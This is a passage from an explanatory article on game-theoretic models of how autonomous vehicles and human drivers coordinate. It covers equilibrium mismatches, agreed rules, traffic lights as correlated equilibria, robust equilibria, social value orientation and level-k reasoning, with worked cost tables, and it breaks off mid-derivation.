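Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested how often mismatches happen and how long they last. In 100 runs from random starting positions, two simulated cars had to merge, each using its own copy of ALGAMES to plan for itself and predict the other. The researchers deliberately gave the two copies very different starting guesses. In about a third of the runs, the cars' first plans didn't match. In one of these, each car planned to let the other go first, but 0.2 seconds later both had settled on the plan in which the car on the ramp went first. Across all the runs, the number of mismatches quickly fell to 2 in 100.

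Most mismatches disappeared because the cars replanned as they drove. As the cars move, one of the equilibria can become impossible, for example because a car can no longer brake or turn hard enough to follow it. When a mismatch persisted, each car typically kept to its own equilibrium. ALGAMES tends to find the equilibrium closest to its starting guess. This keeps a car from switching back and forth between plans, but two cars that start on different equilibria may each stay on their own.

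A test by Engle and colleagues, published in November 2025, had a much worse result. Cars that followed different equilibria without replanning had mostly collided, so the researchers let them replan. At every step, each car observed where the others were and computed the equilibrium that was best for itself. Almost all scenarios still ended in a collision, including a highway merge and an overtaking manoeuvre through the oncoming lane. The cars avoided a collision only in rare cases with simple geometry, such as a race track where they started far apart.

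The disagreement had a different source in each test. In the ALGAMES test it came from the starting guesses, and nothing renewed it once the cars began to move. In the other test, every car went back to its own preferred equilibrium at each step, so replanning brought the conflict back. The steps in that test also lasted a second, whereas ALGAMES can replan more than 60 times a second. Replanning therefore seems to resolve accidental mismatches fairly well, but not mismatches between drivers who each insist on going first. Neither test involved human drivers, though Engle and colleagues suspect that mismatch also causes some crashes between humans.

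Cars can collide even when each sees a game with only one equilibrium, if they are not playing the same game. In another example from Phan-Minh and colleagues, two cars approach a traffic light that has turned yellow. Y knows that the light will stay yellow long enough for both to get through. X wrongly believes that it is about to turn red, and each car assumes that the other shares its belief. The only equilibrium is for both to slow down in X's game and for both to drive on in Y's. X therefore slows down, Y drives on, and they collide. A rule for choosing between equilibria would not have prevented the collision, because the error was in X's perception.

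### Agreeing in advance

The obvious remedy is a rule that both drivers know. *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) uses one for model race cars 12 centimetres long. In its example, one car closely follows another, and each can drive straight on or swing left. The numbers are the cars' positions along the track in metres, with the car ahead listed first, and −1 marks a collision.

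| | Car behind goes straight | Car behind goes left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Car ahead goes straight** | −1, −1 | 0.88, 0.81 |
| **Car ahead goes left** | 0.83, 0.86 | 0.83, 0.81 |

This has the same structure as the crossing game, with "straight" in place of "go". If each driver assumes their own favourite equilibrium will happen, both go straight and collide. Liniger and Lygeros therefore have the cars agree on "rules of the road" before the race. If there are several equilibria, the cars play the one that is best for the car ahead.

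They prove that this rule is equivalent to a simpler one, provided that the car behind can always get out of the way. In the simpler rule, the car ahead picks its best path as if it were alone, and the car behind responds. The software then has to check only one path of the car ahead for collisions, which took 1.2 milliseconds on average instead of about a third of a second.

But the car ahead then has no reason to make room. In 500 simulated races, the probability of collision was 0.54 per cent when the car ahead ignored the car behind and 0.46 per cent when it also tried to avoid collisions. The cars overtook each other 113 times in the first case and 857 times in the second.

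A rule that picks one of the equilibria needs little enforcement. At the crossing, once A expects B to follow the rule, A can't gain by breaking it. In the gap game, a rule requiring drivers to keep the gap would need a penalty.

The rule also has to give both drivers the same answer. "The closer car goes first" can fail to do so when the cars' measurements differ. If A measures its own distance as 10.1 metres and B's as 10.3, while B measures its own as 10.2 and A's as 10.4, each car's measurements put it closer, and both go. Priority to the right avoids this problem, since the car from the south always has the car from the east on its right. It fails when four cars arrive at once from four directions, because each then has another car on its right.

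Both cars must also know the rule. Phan-Minh and colleagues propose writing a car's behaviour as a contract that states what the car guarantees and what it assumes about everyone else. Two cars are compatible if each one's guarantees are among the other's assumptions. In their sample contract, a car guarantees that it will never make a collision inevitable. It obeys traffic law unless that would lead to a collision, and may break the law to get out of a standstill safely. It assumes that other road users won't make a collision inevitable either, and will often, but not always, obey the law. A convention between AVs can be much stricter, because their makers can build it in.

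The cars could share one overall cost function and always play the equilibrium that minimizes it, instead of following a rule for each situation. Engle and colleagues' planner works this way. They argue that, under mild conditions, only one plan has the lowest overall cost, so cars that compute it separately arrive at the same equilibrium.

The ordinary crossing game doesn't meet these conditions if the function is the unweighted sum of the costs, because that sum is 3 at both equilibria. With a weight of 0.6 on A's cost and 0.4 on B's, the weighted cost is 1.2 if A goes first and 1.8 if B does, so A goes first. Someone has to set the weights, and Engle and colleagues suggest an outside arbitrator could do it, for example to settle the right of way.

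At the hurried crossing the plain sum does pick an equilibrium, the one in which A goes first, but B has to know how much of a hurry A is in. If the cars tell each other their costs, each has a reason to exaggerate. Engle and colleagues also see a problem in getting cars to follow a plan that favours another car. Because the plan is an equilibrium, a car can't gain by deviating alone, but it can gain by pushing the other car into its own preferred equilibrium, perhaps by moving early.

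### Working out which equilibrium the other car follows

Human drivers have not signed up to any AV's cost function. An AV also has no access to other road users' intentions or planned manoeuvres, as Rahmani and colleagues point out, and has to infer them from how they move. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020) applies this idea to the choice between equilibria. The car keeps a list of candidate equilibria, each with a weight, and repeats these steps:

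1. Observe where everybody is now.
2. For each candidate, solve the game again from the previous moment, using the candidate as the starting guess.
3. Predict where everybody should be now if the others had followed that candidate.
4. Multiply the candidate's weight by the probability of the actual observation under that prediction.
5. Merge candidates that have turned into the same equilibrium, and carry out one's own part of the candidate with the highest weight.

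At the crossing there would be two candidates, with equal weights at first. Suppose B should be driving at 8 metres per second by now if it means to go and at 6 if it means to yield, with errors that follow a bell curve and are typically 1 metre per second. A measures 7.6, which is 3.3 times as likely if B means to go as if it means to yield, so the first candidate's weight rises to 77 per cent. A second measurement that favours it equally raises the weight to 92 per cent, and A yields.

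The method needs good estimates of the other driver's costs, and it assumes that the other driver is following one of the candidate equilibria. It also needs time, because as long as both equilibria have B approaching at the same speed, B's motion doesn't show which one B is following. If both cars use the method, they could in principle keep switching between slowing down and speeding up. Each sees the other keep its speed, concludes that the other means to go, and slows down. Each then sees the other slowing down and speeds up again. Le Cleac'h and colleagues recommend this kind of inference for the few mismatches that remain after replanning. In those cases the other car sticks to one equilibrium, so the method should work well.

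It does make the car that infers give way to the car that insists, and drivers who notice this have a reason to insist.

### A signal that both drivers receive

A traffic light settles who goes, so neither driver has to infer what the other will do. Suppose it shows green to A and red to B half the time, and the reverse otherwise. Each driver knows that the other sees the opposite colour, so the light selects one of the two equilibria and neither driver gains by ignoring it. Over many encounters, each driver's average cost is 1.5.

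This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann published in 1974. In general, a mediator draws a joint plan at random from known probabilities and tells each player only their own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can do better by disobeying, given what they can infer about the others' instructions from their own. Engle and colleagues suggest using correlated equilibria in competitive settings, where players won't accept a shared cost function, but leave this to future work.

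The table compares the crossing game's average costs under the different arrangements.

| How the drivers settle it | Chance that both go | Cost to each driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One driver always has priority | 0 | 0 and 3 |
| A light favours each half the time | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 1 in 640 | 3.96 |
| Both always yield | 0 | 4 |
| Each picks an equilibrium by coin toss | 1 in 4 | 26.75 |

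A driver with a green light should go only if the chance that the other car runs its red light is below 4/101, the same figure as in the mixed equilibrium. With a crash penalty of 10,000 seconds, the chance has to be below 0.04 per cent. A signal can't improve the outcome of the gap game, because closing the gap is always the best response.

### When the other side doesn't play its part

Even if both sides have the same equilibrium in mind, one of them may deviate from it. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, July 2025) describes an AV approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the street. The car can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In the two pure equilibria, either the car maintains its speed and the family waits, or the car stops and the family crosses.

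The car prefers the first. But if the family steps out after all, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family. The natural choice is for the car to slow down while the family waits. Slowing down lowers the car's payoff only a little, and it leaves room for an emergency manoeuvre if the family does step out. But this is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the family is certain to wait, the car gains by not slowing down.

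The following costs for the car are made up, but they have the same structure and are in seconds.

| | Family waits | Family crosses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Car maintains speed** | 0 | 100 |
| **Car slows down** | 1 | 5 |
| **Car stops** | 4 | 4 |

If the family crosses with probability q, the expected costs are 100q, 1 + 4q and 4. Maintaining speed is best only while q is below 1/96, or about 1 per cent, and slowing down is best from there up to 75 per cent. In the equilibrium where the family waits, q is exactly zero, so the car maintains speed, which is best only if the family almost never deviates.

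A more cautious car could ignore what the family is likely to do and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Game theorists call this a security strategy. In the example it makes the car stop and the family wait, so neither moves.

Lanzetti and colleagues propose a compromise, the strategically robust equilibrium. Each player assumes that the others will roughly follow the equilibrium, but guards against the worst thing they could do within a distance ε of it. In terms of costs, player i chooses the strategy p_i that achieves

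minimum over p_i of [ maximum over σ in B_ε(p_-i) of J_i(p_i, σ) ]

Here p_-i is what the others do at the equilibrium, and B_ε(p_-i) is the set of behaviours within distance ε of it. The distance measures how much probability has to move between actions to turn one behaviour into another, and how far. The modeller decides how far apart two actions are, and can set stopping closer to slowing down than to maintaining speed. If there are only two actions, one unit apart, ε is the largest probability that can move from one to the other. If ε is zero, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and if ε is large enough, each player chooses a security strategy.

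With the made-up costs and ε = 0.05, in the worst case the family crosses with a probability of 5 per cent. The car's costs are then 5 for maintaining speed, 1.2 for slowing down and 4 for stopping, so it slows down.

Lanzetti and colleagues' own payoffs give the same pattern. The Nash equilibria remain up to ε = 0.03. Above 0.03, the car slows down in the equilibrium where the family waits. This is the only equilibrium from 0.11 to 0.65, and above 0.65 the car stops and the family waits. Once 3 per cent of pedestrians step out when they should wait, slowing down gives the car a better average result than maintaining speed, and a less variable one.

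In this example, robustness removes the ambiguity as well as the danger, since only one equilibrium remains for a wide range of ε. Lanzetti and colleagues think that most human drivers would also slow down, but they offer no driving data to support this. They also found that robust players could do better than Nash players in other games, such as a two-driver version of Braess's network, where robustness shortened both drivers' trips. Robust equilibria exist under the same conditions as Nash equilibria and are, in theory, no harder to find.

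The two small games show the limits of robust equilibrium. In the gap game, both drivers close the gap at any level of robustness. The crossing game has no intermediate action, such as approaching slowly. If ε is above 4/101, neither driver can rely on the other to yield, and in the only robust equilibrium each goes with a probability of about 1 per cent. The expected cost is 3.96, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. Collisions are one sixteenth as frequent, but the drivers still wait for each other almost every time. A planner can therefore gain a lot from having intermediate actions available.

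Someone also has to choose ε. An AV maker could base it on how often pedestrians at a given kind of crossing step out unexpectedly, but rare behaviour is hard to measure, and too high a value brings traffic to a halt.

### The car that always yields

An AV that yields whenever it is in doubt avoids the worst mismatch. But if other road users know this, their best response is to go. The outcome is an equilibrium with a social cost of only 3, or 10 if the AV is the one in a hurry, but the AV bears all of it every time.

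Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, models the meeting of a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk as a game of chicken. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he explains that pedestrians usually yield to human drivers, even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is neither drunk nor distracted, and pedestrians know it will obey the law. So in the model, the pedestrian yields to a human driver but walks out in front of a self-driving car if it can see far enough and is moving slowly enough to brake in time.

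Millard-Ball expects this to help cities become friendlier to pedestrians. But it would also slow AVs down in city traffic and might put people off using them, according to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time. If a pedestrian steps out every few seconds, a car that always yields doesn't move. These are predictions from a model, and Millard-Ball had not tested them on a street when the university's magazine interviewed him for *driving change*.

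The argument depends on pedestrians recognising AVs. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's own caveat that, while AVs are still being introduced, people may not be able to tell which cars are automated and may wait to make sure a car has seen them.

The crossing game gives an idea of how much protection this offers. Suppose that human drivers go half the time, AVs always yield, and nobody can tell them apart. A pedestrian gains by stepping out only if the chance that the next car goes is below 4/101, which requires more than 92 per cent of cars to be automated. With a penalty of 10,000 seconds for being hit, the share has to exceed 99.9 per cent. If AVs are easy to recognise, pedestrians can take advantage of the first one.

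A cautious car could deter people by sometimes not yielding. To make a pedestrian in the crossing game hesitate, it would have to go at least 4 times in 101, or 4 times in 10,001 with the higher penalty. Human drivers pose a similar risk through inattention, but an AV maker would have to program it deliberately. Phan-Minh and colleagues' contract forbids this, since a car must never make a collision inevitable. The promise makes AVs easier to predict, and pedestrians also learn from it that they can step out.

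## Drivers who give weight to others

The drivers in the crossing and gap games care only about their own delay. Real drivers often slow down to let somebody in, although it costs them a few seconds and they will probably never meet the other person again. Psychologists measure this kind of concern as social value orientation, an angle φ that states how much weight a person gives to somebody else's outcome relative to their own. In a game with two drivers, A then minimises

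cos φ_A · J_A + sin φ_A · J_B

instead of J_A alone, and B does the same with the roles swapped. At φ = 0° a driver is selfish. At 45° both costs have equal weight, so the driver in effect minimises the social cost, and at 90° only the other driver's cost counts. A driver with a negative angle will accept some delay in order to delay the other.

A Nash equilibrium is defined as before, except that best responses now depend on the weighted costs. *Towards Network Games with Social Preferences* (2010) calls these perceived costs, but still calculates the social cost by adding up the drivers' actual costs. A joint plan therefore has the same social cost even if the weights lower its perceived cost.

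### What concern does to the two games

In the gap game, suppose B keeps the gap. A's weighted cost is 2 cos φ + 2 sin φ for keeping it too, and cos φ + 4 sin φ for closing it. Keeping is better when cos φ < 2 sin φ, or

tan φ > 1/2

which means an angle above about 27°. If B closes the gap, the comparison is 4 cos φ + sin φ against 3 cos φ + 3 sin φ, which gives the same threshold. Either way, closing saves A one second and delays B by two, so A keeps the gap once a second of B's time counts for more than half a second of A's own.

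If both drivers are above 27°, the only equilibrium is for both to keep the gap, and the social cost falls from 6 to 4. This takes only moderate concern for the other driver. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) lists the usual bands, which count anyone between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial and anyone between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic. Most prosocial drivers would therefore keep the gap, and no individualistic driver would.

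Concern for the other driver doesn't remove either pure equilibrium at the crossing, at any angle from 0° to 90°, because A's best response to B is also the better choice for B. If B goes, both drivers do better when A yields. If B yields, both do better when A goes, since B would otherwise wait 4 seconds instead of 3.

The worse outcome at the hurried crossing, in which B goes first, is still an equilibrium, because either driver would cause a crash or a standstill by switching alone. Whenever every driver is at 45°, the social optimum is an equilibrium, because no driver can lower the total cost from there. The price of stability is then 1, but worse equilibria can remain.

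Something else has to settle who goes first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, had 96 people play 3,456 short games in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. The first to cross earned 50 points, players lost points for changing speed, and in a collision the vehicle lost 100 points and the pedestrian 150. Players were more likely to go first if they started closer or faster. When neither had a head start, the vehicle went first more often, as its lower penalty would suggest.

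Yang and colleagues also computed an angle for each player throughout the game. In the smoothest encounters the two angles soon added up to about 90°, and in collisions the sum stayed lower. This makes some mathematical sense, because two players whose angles add up to 90° minimise the same function. At 20° and 70°, for example, both players weight the first player's cost by cos 20° and the second's by sin 20°. But the researchers derived the angles from how far and how fast each player had moved, so a player who hurried got a low angle whatever the motive. The result is therefore close to a restatement of the fact that encounters go well when one player goes and the other yields. The effect of the head start is more informative, because both players can see the head start.

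### Estimating the angle from recorded driving

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought social value orientation into the planning of AVs. They used recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101 and estimated each driver's angle as follows:

1. Learn from the recordings how drivers trade off things like progress, comfort and distance from other cars.
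2. For each of many candidate angles, compute the Nash equilibrium and the trajectory that it predicts for the driver.
3. Compare these trajectories with what the driver did. The closer the match, the more likely the angle.
4. Predict the driver's next movements with the most likely angle, and repeat as new observations come in.

In one merge, both drivers looked selfish at first, and the highway driver left no room. A few seconds later the highway driver dropped back, and that driver's estimated angle rose. After the other car had merged, the highway driver closed the gap, and the angle fell again.

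The table gives the average squared error of predicted positions, relative to a model that treats other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Prediction | Relative error |
| --- | --- |
| Other cars as lane-keeping obstacles | 1.000 |
| Nash equilibrium, selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Nash equilibrium, best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Nash equilibrium, angle estimated continuously | 0.753 |

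Most of the 25 per cent reduction in error comes from the angle, since equilibrium between selfish drivers reduces the error by only 5 per cent. The errors are squared, so the full reduction is about 13 per cent in distance. It is also unclear how much of the gain reflects concern for others, because an angle that can change from moment to moment can make up for anything the model leaves out. For example, a driver who drops back because of a phone call would look considerate in the model.

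The same doubt applies to the finding that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, because they may just have been running out of lane. Schwarting and colleagues also showed an AV turning left across oncoming traffic. It waited for two selfish drivers to pass and turned in front of a considerate one, but this was shown only in simulation.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone's outcome, including their own. It also points out that drivers usually can't see what others are trying to achieve, so they can realistically care only about what they can infer, such as others' safety and comfort.

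Collisions are a further difficulty because avoiding one benefits both drivers, so the benefit does not belong in either driver's cost function alone. In *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023) therefore use an angle to weigh a driver's individual reward (progress and keeping to the normal path) against a group reward for staying clear of the other car. They filmed a Shanghai intersection in the afternoon rush hour and extracted 613 encounters between a car turning left and one going straight on. Estimating the angle reduced the average error of predictions over the next 1.2 seconds by 9.0 per cent, and the error at the end of that period by 14.5 per cent.

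Drivers going straight, who had priority, were close to selfish, with average angles between −2° and 3°. Those who turned left after yielding averaged 11°. The drivers who turned first fell into two groups, one cooperative (15°) and one competitive (−19°). The competitive group had a larger head start, about 3.5 seconds against 2.8, but the time between the two cars at the crossing point did not differ significantly between the groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the competitive drivers pushed ahead to show that they would not yield. If so, a driver can have a low angle because of signalling rather than selfishness.

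A test on other recordings suggests that drivers are self-interested. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) compared a Nash model of selfish drivers with a cooperative version of the same model, using 96 drivers whose data wasn't used to fit either model. The selfish model's error was 0.32 metres lower, against an average error of about 7.5 metres. The difference is small, and the comparison doesn't rule out moderate concern for others, or concern that comes and goes, as in the highway merges.

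### When concern destroys an equilibrium

With two actions per driver, weights only change which cells of the table are equilibria. When drivers choose from a continuous range of actions, an equilibrium may not exist at some angles.

Suppose two cars meet head-on on a wide track. A moves x metres to its right and B moves y metres to its right. Each would ideally move half a metre but also wants to be far from the other, so A's cost is

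J_A = 4(x − ½)² − (x + y)²

and B's is the same with x and y swapped. If both drivers are selfish, each moves 1 metre at the equilibrium. If both have the angle φ, each moves 1/(1 − tan φ) metres, which is 2 metres at 27° and 10 metres at 42°. At exactly 45°, A's best response is to move one metre further than B, and B's is to move one metre further than A. No pair of positions satisfies both, so there is no equilibrium. Just above 45° an equilibrium exists again, but both cars swerve a long way to the left.

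Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, work out when this happens in two-player games with quadratic costs. For a driver to have a best response at all, the weighted cost has to curve upwards as the driver's own action changes:

a cos φ + d sin φ > 0

Here a and d are the curvatures of the driver's own cost and the other driver's cost with respect to the driver's own action. In the example, a is 6 and d is −2, so best responses exist only below about 72°. Even below that limit, the equilibrium can diverge at isolated combinations of angles, such as 45° for both drivers here.

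Whether such combinations exist depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the two cost functions and the drivers' relative weights. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the equilibrium stays within a bounded region, but if any are negative, it can go to infinity. The equilibrium stays bounded, for example, when each driver's cost is bowl-shaped in both actions together and the angles add up to 90°, because both drivers then minimise the same bowl-shaped function, which has a single lowest point.

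Calderone and Oishi also simulated two vehicles with crossing paths. With both angles at 22.5°, the trajectories stayed close to the selfish equilibrium. When the two angles were equal, the equilibrium diverged to infinity at about 38° and again at about 57°, and the trajectories changed erratically near those angles. Calderone and Oishi report that this happens quite often in such games.

The runaway swerve depends on a cost that keeps falling as the cars move apart, no matter how far apart they already are. A closeness cost that falls to zero beyond a safety distance would prevent it. But a planner that replaces its costs with quadratic ones could still produce the swerve, and an engineer who gradually raises the weight an AV gives to other drivers would have no warning.

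### Choosing the weights

An AV planner has to take drivers' angles as given, but a designer can choose how much weight automated vehicles give to one another. Chen, Bayiz and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship Design for Socially-Aware Behavior in Static Games*, treat this choice as an optimisation problem. Vehicle i's cost becomes a weighted sum of all the vehicles' costs, with one weight for each type of relationship, such as car to car or car to ambulance. The software computes an equilibrium for the current weights, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the social cost at that equilibrium, adjusts the weights and repeats. It can aim to lower the social cost of either the worst equilibrium or the best one. The equilibria are quantal response equilibria, in which drivers sometimes make mistakes.

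In one example, three cars and an ambulance each choose between two lanes. The delay in lane a equals the number of vehicles in lane a, and the delay in lane b is twice the number in lane b. The social cost is the sum of the delays, with the ambulance's counted eight times. If the drivers make no mistakes, any split with three vehicles in lane a and one in lane b is an equilibrium. The social cost is 25 if the ambulance has lane b to itself and 32 if a car does, so the weights drivers give to others can help by steering the vehicles away from the worse equilibria.

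With the best weights the method found, the cars gave positive weight to the ambulance, as expected, but negative weight to one another, which Chen and colleagues call counter-intuitive. A plausible reason is that the negative weights keep the cars together. Suppose all three cars are in lane b, with a delay of 6 each, and the ambulance is alone in lane a. A car that moved to lane a would save itself 4, delay the ambulance by 1 and save the other two cars 2 each. A car that gives weight only to itself and the ambulance stays in lane b if it weights the ambulance's delay more than four times as heavily as its own. If it also gives each of the other cars a weight of −½, it stays if it weights the ambulance's delay more than twice as heavily as its own.

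The examples have only three or four vehicles that each make a single choice, and the method can miss the worst equilibrium because it searches from random starting points. It also requires vehicles to accept the weights they are given, which rules out human drivers.

### Considerate cars among selfish drivers

If A is at 45° and B is selfish, A keeps the gap and B closes it, giving A a cost of 4 and B a cost of 1. The social cost of 5 is lower than the 6 when both close, but A's passengers would have had a cost of only 3 in a selfish car.

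Suppose half of drivers are considerate and drivers meet at random. Half is roughly the share of prosocial people in the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite. Considerate drivers then lose 3 seconds on average, the same as on a road where everybody is selfish, while selfish drivers lose 2. Whatever the shares are, a selfish driver always loses one second less than a considerate one, so nobody has a selfish reason to buy the considerate car.

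The problem could also grow over time, since Zhao and colleagues mention the worry that human drivers may learn to bully cooperative AVs, much as pedestrians could take advantage of cars known always to yield. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes an AV's sympathy for human drivers, which they may not return, from its cooperation with other AVs, which can all have the same orientation. An AV could therefore give more weight to other AVs than to humans. In the gap game, this protects its passengers from selfish humans but loses the benefit of keeping the gap with considerate ones.

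The AV can also adapt to the other driver. Schwarting and colleagues let it estimate the driver's angle and change its own to suit the situation, for example by becoming more competitive in a merge. If the AV keeps the gap only for drivers who keep theirs, a selfish driver who knows this would face a cost of 2 for keeping the gap and 3 for not keeping it, and so would keep it. This works only if the AV can see what the other driver is doing in time to respond, and an angle estimated from a few seconds of motion may be wrong.

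Simulations suggest that considerate AVs are worthwhile even among aggressive drivers. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021) trained AVs to value the outcomes of all vehicles and found that highway merges became safer than with selfish AVs, even though the AVs weren't told how much weight the human drivers gave to others. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022), the gain from altruistic AVs grew as the simulated human drivers became more aggressive. However, these humans followed standard formulas for keeping distance and changing lanes, so they could not learn to take advantage of the AVs. A gain for traffic as a whole also doesn't resolve the objection that the AV's own passengers are worse off.

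Yang and colleagues tested a considerate agent against real people. They gave a language model three norms (make the outcome clear early, take the role that complements the other player's, and respect a visible advantage) and trained a faster program to copy its decisions. In the pedestrian and vehicle game, this program scored 24 per cent more than people had scored when playing each other, and the combined score was 43 per cent higher. So a considerate agent need not lose out, at least when it also claims priority where it has the advantage. But people have much less time to discover an agent's weaknesses in a laboratory game than over years of sharing the road with it.

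Makers can look for such weaknesses before a car reaches the road. In *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained simulated highway drivers with orientations from selfish to almost fully altruistic, and had them meet an AV that was trying to merge. A search procedure then concentrated on the kinds of driver and starting positions that the AV handled badly. It covered more of the AV's failures than the other methods they tried for choosing test cases.

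## Models of drivers with limited reasoning

The simulated drivers that Wang and colleagues trained for testing AVs differed in how selfish they were and how they reasoned, but none of them computed a Nash equilibrium. The simplest followed a fixed speed profile whatever the AV did. Others assumed the AV would do the same and planned around it, and the most sophisticated expected the AV to plan around them.

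Without a convention to follow, two drivers who have just met need a lot of reasoning to reach an equilibrium. Each has to find their own best trajectory, out of infinitely many, given what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects them to do, and so on. Bounded rationality is decision-making limited by time, attention or reasoning. Models of it assume that drivers reason only a few steps about each other, make errors, or consider a small number of trajectories.

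*Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (2025) adds a perception threshold below which drivers do not react to differences in cost. In the gap game, this alone can make "both keep" last, because a driver who doesn't notice a one-second difference has no reason to close the gap.

### Reasoning a fixed number of steps

In a level-k model, a level-0 driver follows a simple rule without considering what the other driver will decide. A level-1 driver plays a best response to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver to a level-1 driver, and so on. Suppose a level-0 driver at the crossing goes half the time.

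- Level 1 faces an expected cost of 50 for going and 3.5 for yielding, and yields.
- Level 2 expects the other car to yield. Going costs 0 and yielding costs 4, so level 2 goes.
- Level 3 expects the other car to go and therefore yields.

Level-1 drivers yield, level-2 drivers go, and higher levels continue to alternate. When a level-1 driver meets a level-2 driver, the level-2 driver goes first, which is an equilibrium even though neither driver looked for one. Two level-1 drivers both yield and lose 4 seconds each. Two level-2 drivers collide because each expects the other to be level-1 and yield. If half of all drivers are level-1 and half are level-2, the average loss is 26.75 seconds, the same as when each driver tosses a coin to pick an equilibrium.

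The model assumes that every driver above level 0 mistakenly believes the others reason exactly one step less. *CHARMS* (2025) justifies this assumption with evidence that people overestimate their own reasoning. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) cites experiments in which nobody reasoned beyond level 3, and notes that this limit may depend on the game. Those experiments did not involve driving. According to Rahmani and colleagues, calibrating the mix of levels from recorded traffic could make simulated traffic more realistic.

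Level-k models are popular with engineers partly because they are easy to compute. Each level is an ordinary planning problem in which the other car's behaviour is already given, so there is no need to solve for all the cars together. In the crossing game, they also predict a definite action, whereas the equilibria don't determine which car goes first. In the gap game, they predict the same behaviour as the equilibrium, with every driver from level 1 upwards closing the gap.

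The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer and colleagues published in 2004, partly corrects the level-k assumption that all other drivers reason exactly one level lower. A level-k driver in this model responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, in proportion to how common they are. The shares of drivers at each level follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, and *General Social Agents* (2025) reports that Camerer and colleagues often got accurate predictions with τ = 1.5.

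With that value, 22 per cent of drivers are level-0, 33 per cent are level-1 and 25 per cent are level-2. A level-2 driver believes that 40 per cent of other drivers are level-0 and the rest are level-1, and so expects the other car to go with a probability of 20 per cent. The expected cost is then 20 for going and 3.8 for yielding, so level-2 drivers now yield. Higher levels yield too, because they believe that at least 22 per cent of drivers are level-0. This gives at least an 11 per cent chance that the other car goes, well above the threshold of 4/101. Only level-0 drivers ever go, so both cars go in about 1 encounter in 80 and both yield in 79 per cent.

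A small change in what drivers believe about one another therefore switches the level-2 driver from always going to never going.

### Why the level-0 rule matters

All the higher levels respond, directly or indirectly, to level 0, so the modeller's choice of level-0 rule matters a lot. Random choice is the traditional rule, but few drivers enter a crossing at random. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) uses two rules that depend only on a driver's own outcomes. Under maxmax, a driver picks the action with the best possible outcome. At the crossing, the driver goes, because going could cost 0 and yielding costs at least 3. Maxmin is another name for the security strategy. At the crossing, it picks yielding, which costs at most 4, whereas going could cost 100.

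| Level-0 rule | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | goes half the time | yields | goes | yields |
| Maxmax | goes | yields | goes | yields |
| Maxmin | yields | goes | yields | goes |

Changing maxmax to maxmin reverses every driver's action, so "level 2" does not by itself describe any way of driving.

Models of driving often assume that a level-0 driver treats all other cars as stationary obstacles. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses this assumption to simulate crossings, T-junctions and roundabouts without traffic lights. Level-0 drivers are aggressive because they expect no other car to move into their path. Level-1 drivers are therefore cautious, and level-2 drivers are aggressive. Every quarter of a second, each simulated driver looks one second ahead and chooses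 among six actions, such as braking hard or turning left.

Tian and colleagues had three cars meet at each type of junction. When the cars were a mix of levels 1 and 2, they generally sorted out who went first. Three level-1 cars could get stuck waiting for each other, and three level-2 cars could collide. So the crossing game's results also appear in moving traffic, where drivers can see each other coming and change their minds. A level-2 driver who sees the other car approaching still expects it to yield at the next moment. These failures didn't happen every time, and Tian and colleagues chose the starting positions in their examples to show them.

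*Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) models only levels 0 and 1, in effect drivers who push ahead and drivers who give way. It leaves out level-2 drivers because they behave much like level-0 drivers under this rule. Levels 0 and 2 are also hard to tell apart from a car's motion.

### Drivers who make mistakes

Level-k drivers choose their actions without error, even if their beliefs are wrong. Another group of models lets drivers err, but makes costly errors rarer. The usual formula is the logit response, in which a driver chooses action a with probability

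P(a) = e^(−λJ(a)) / (sum of e^(−λJ(a')) over all the actions a')

J(a) is the expected cost of the action, and λ is the driver's precision. At λ = 0 the driver chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches an exact best response. With costs in seconds and λ = 1, a driver picks an action that is 1 second better than the alternative 73 per cent of the time, and one that is 4 seconds better 98 per cent of the time.

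In a quantal response equilibrium, each driver chooses actions with probabilities that are a logit response to the other drivers' probabilities. Drivers make errors, and each correctly accounts for the others' errors. *EvoQRE* (2026) proposes using this equilibrium in traffic simulators, whose game-theoretic models otherwise assume that drivers optimise perfectly.

If both drivers at the crossing go with the same probability p, the expected costs of going and yielding are again 100p and 4 − p, and the equilibrium condition is

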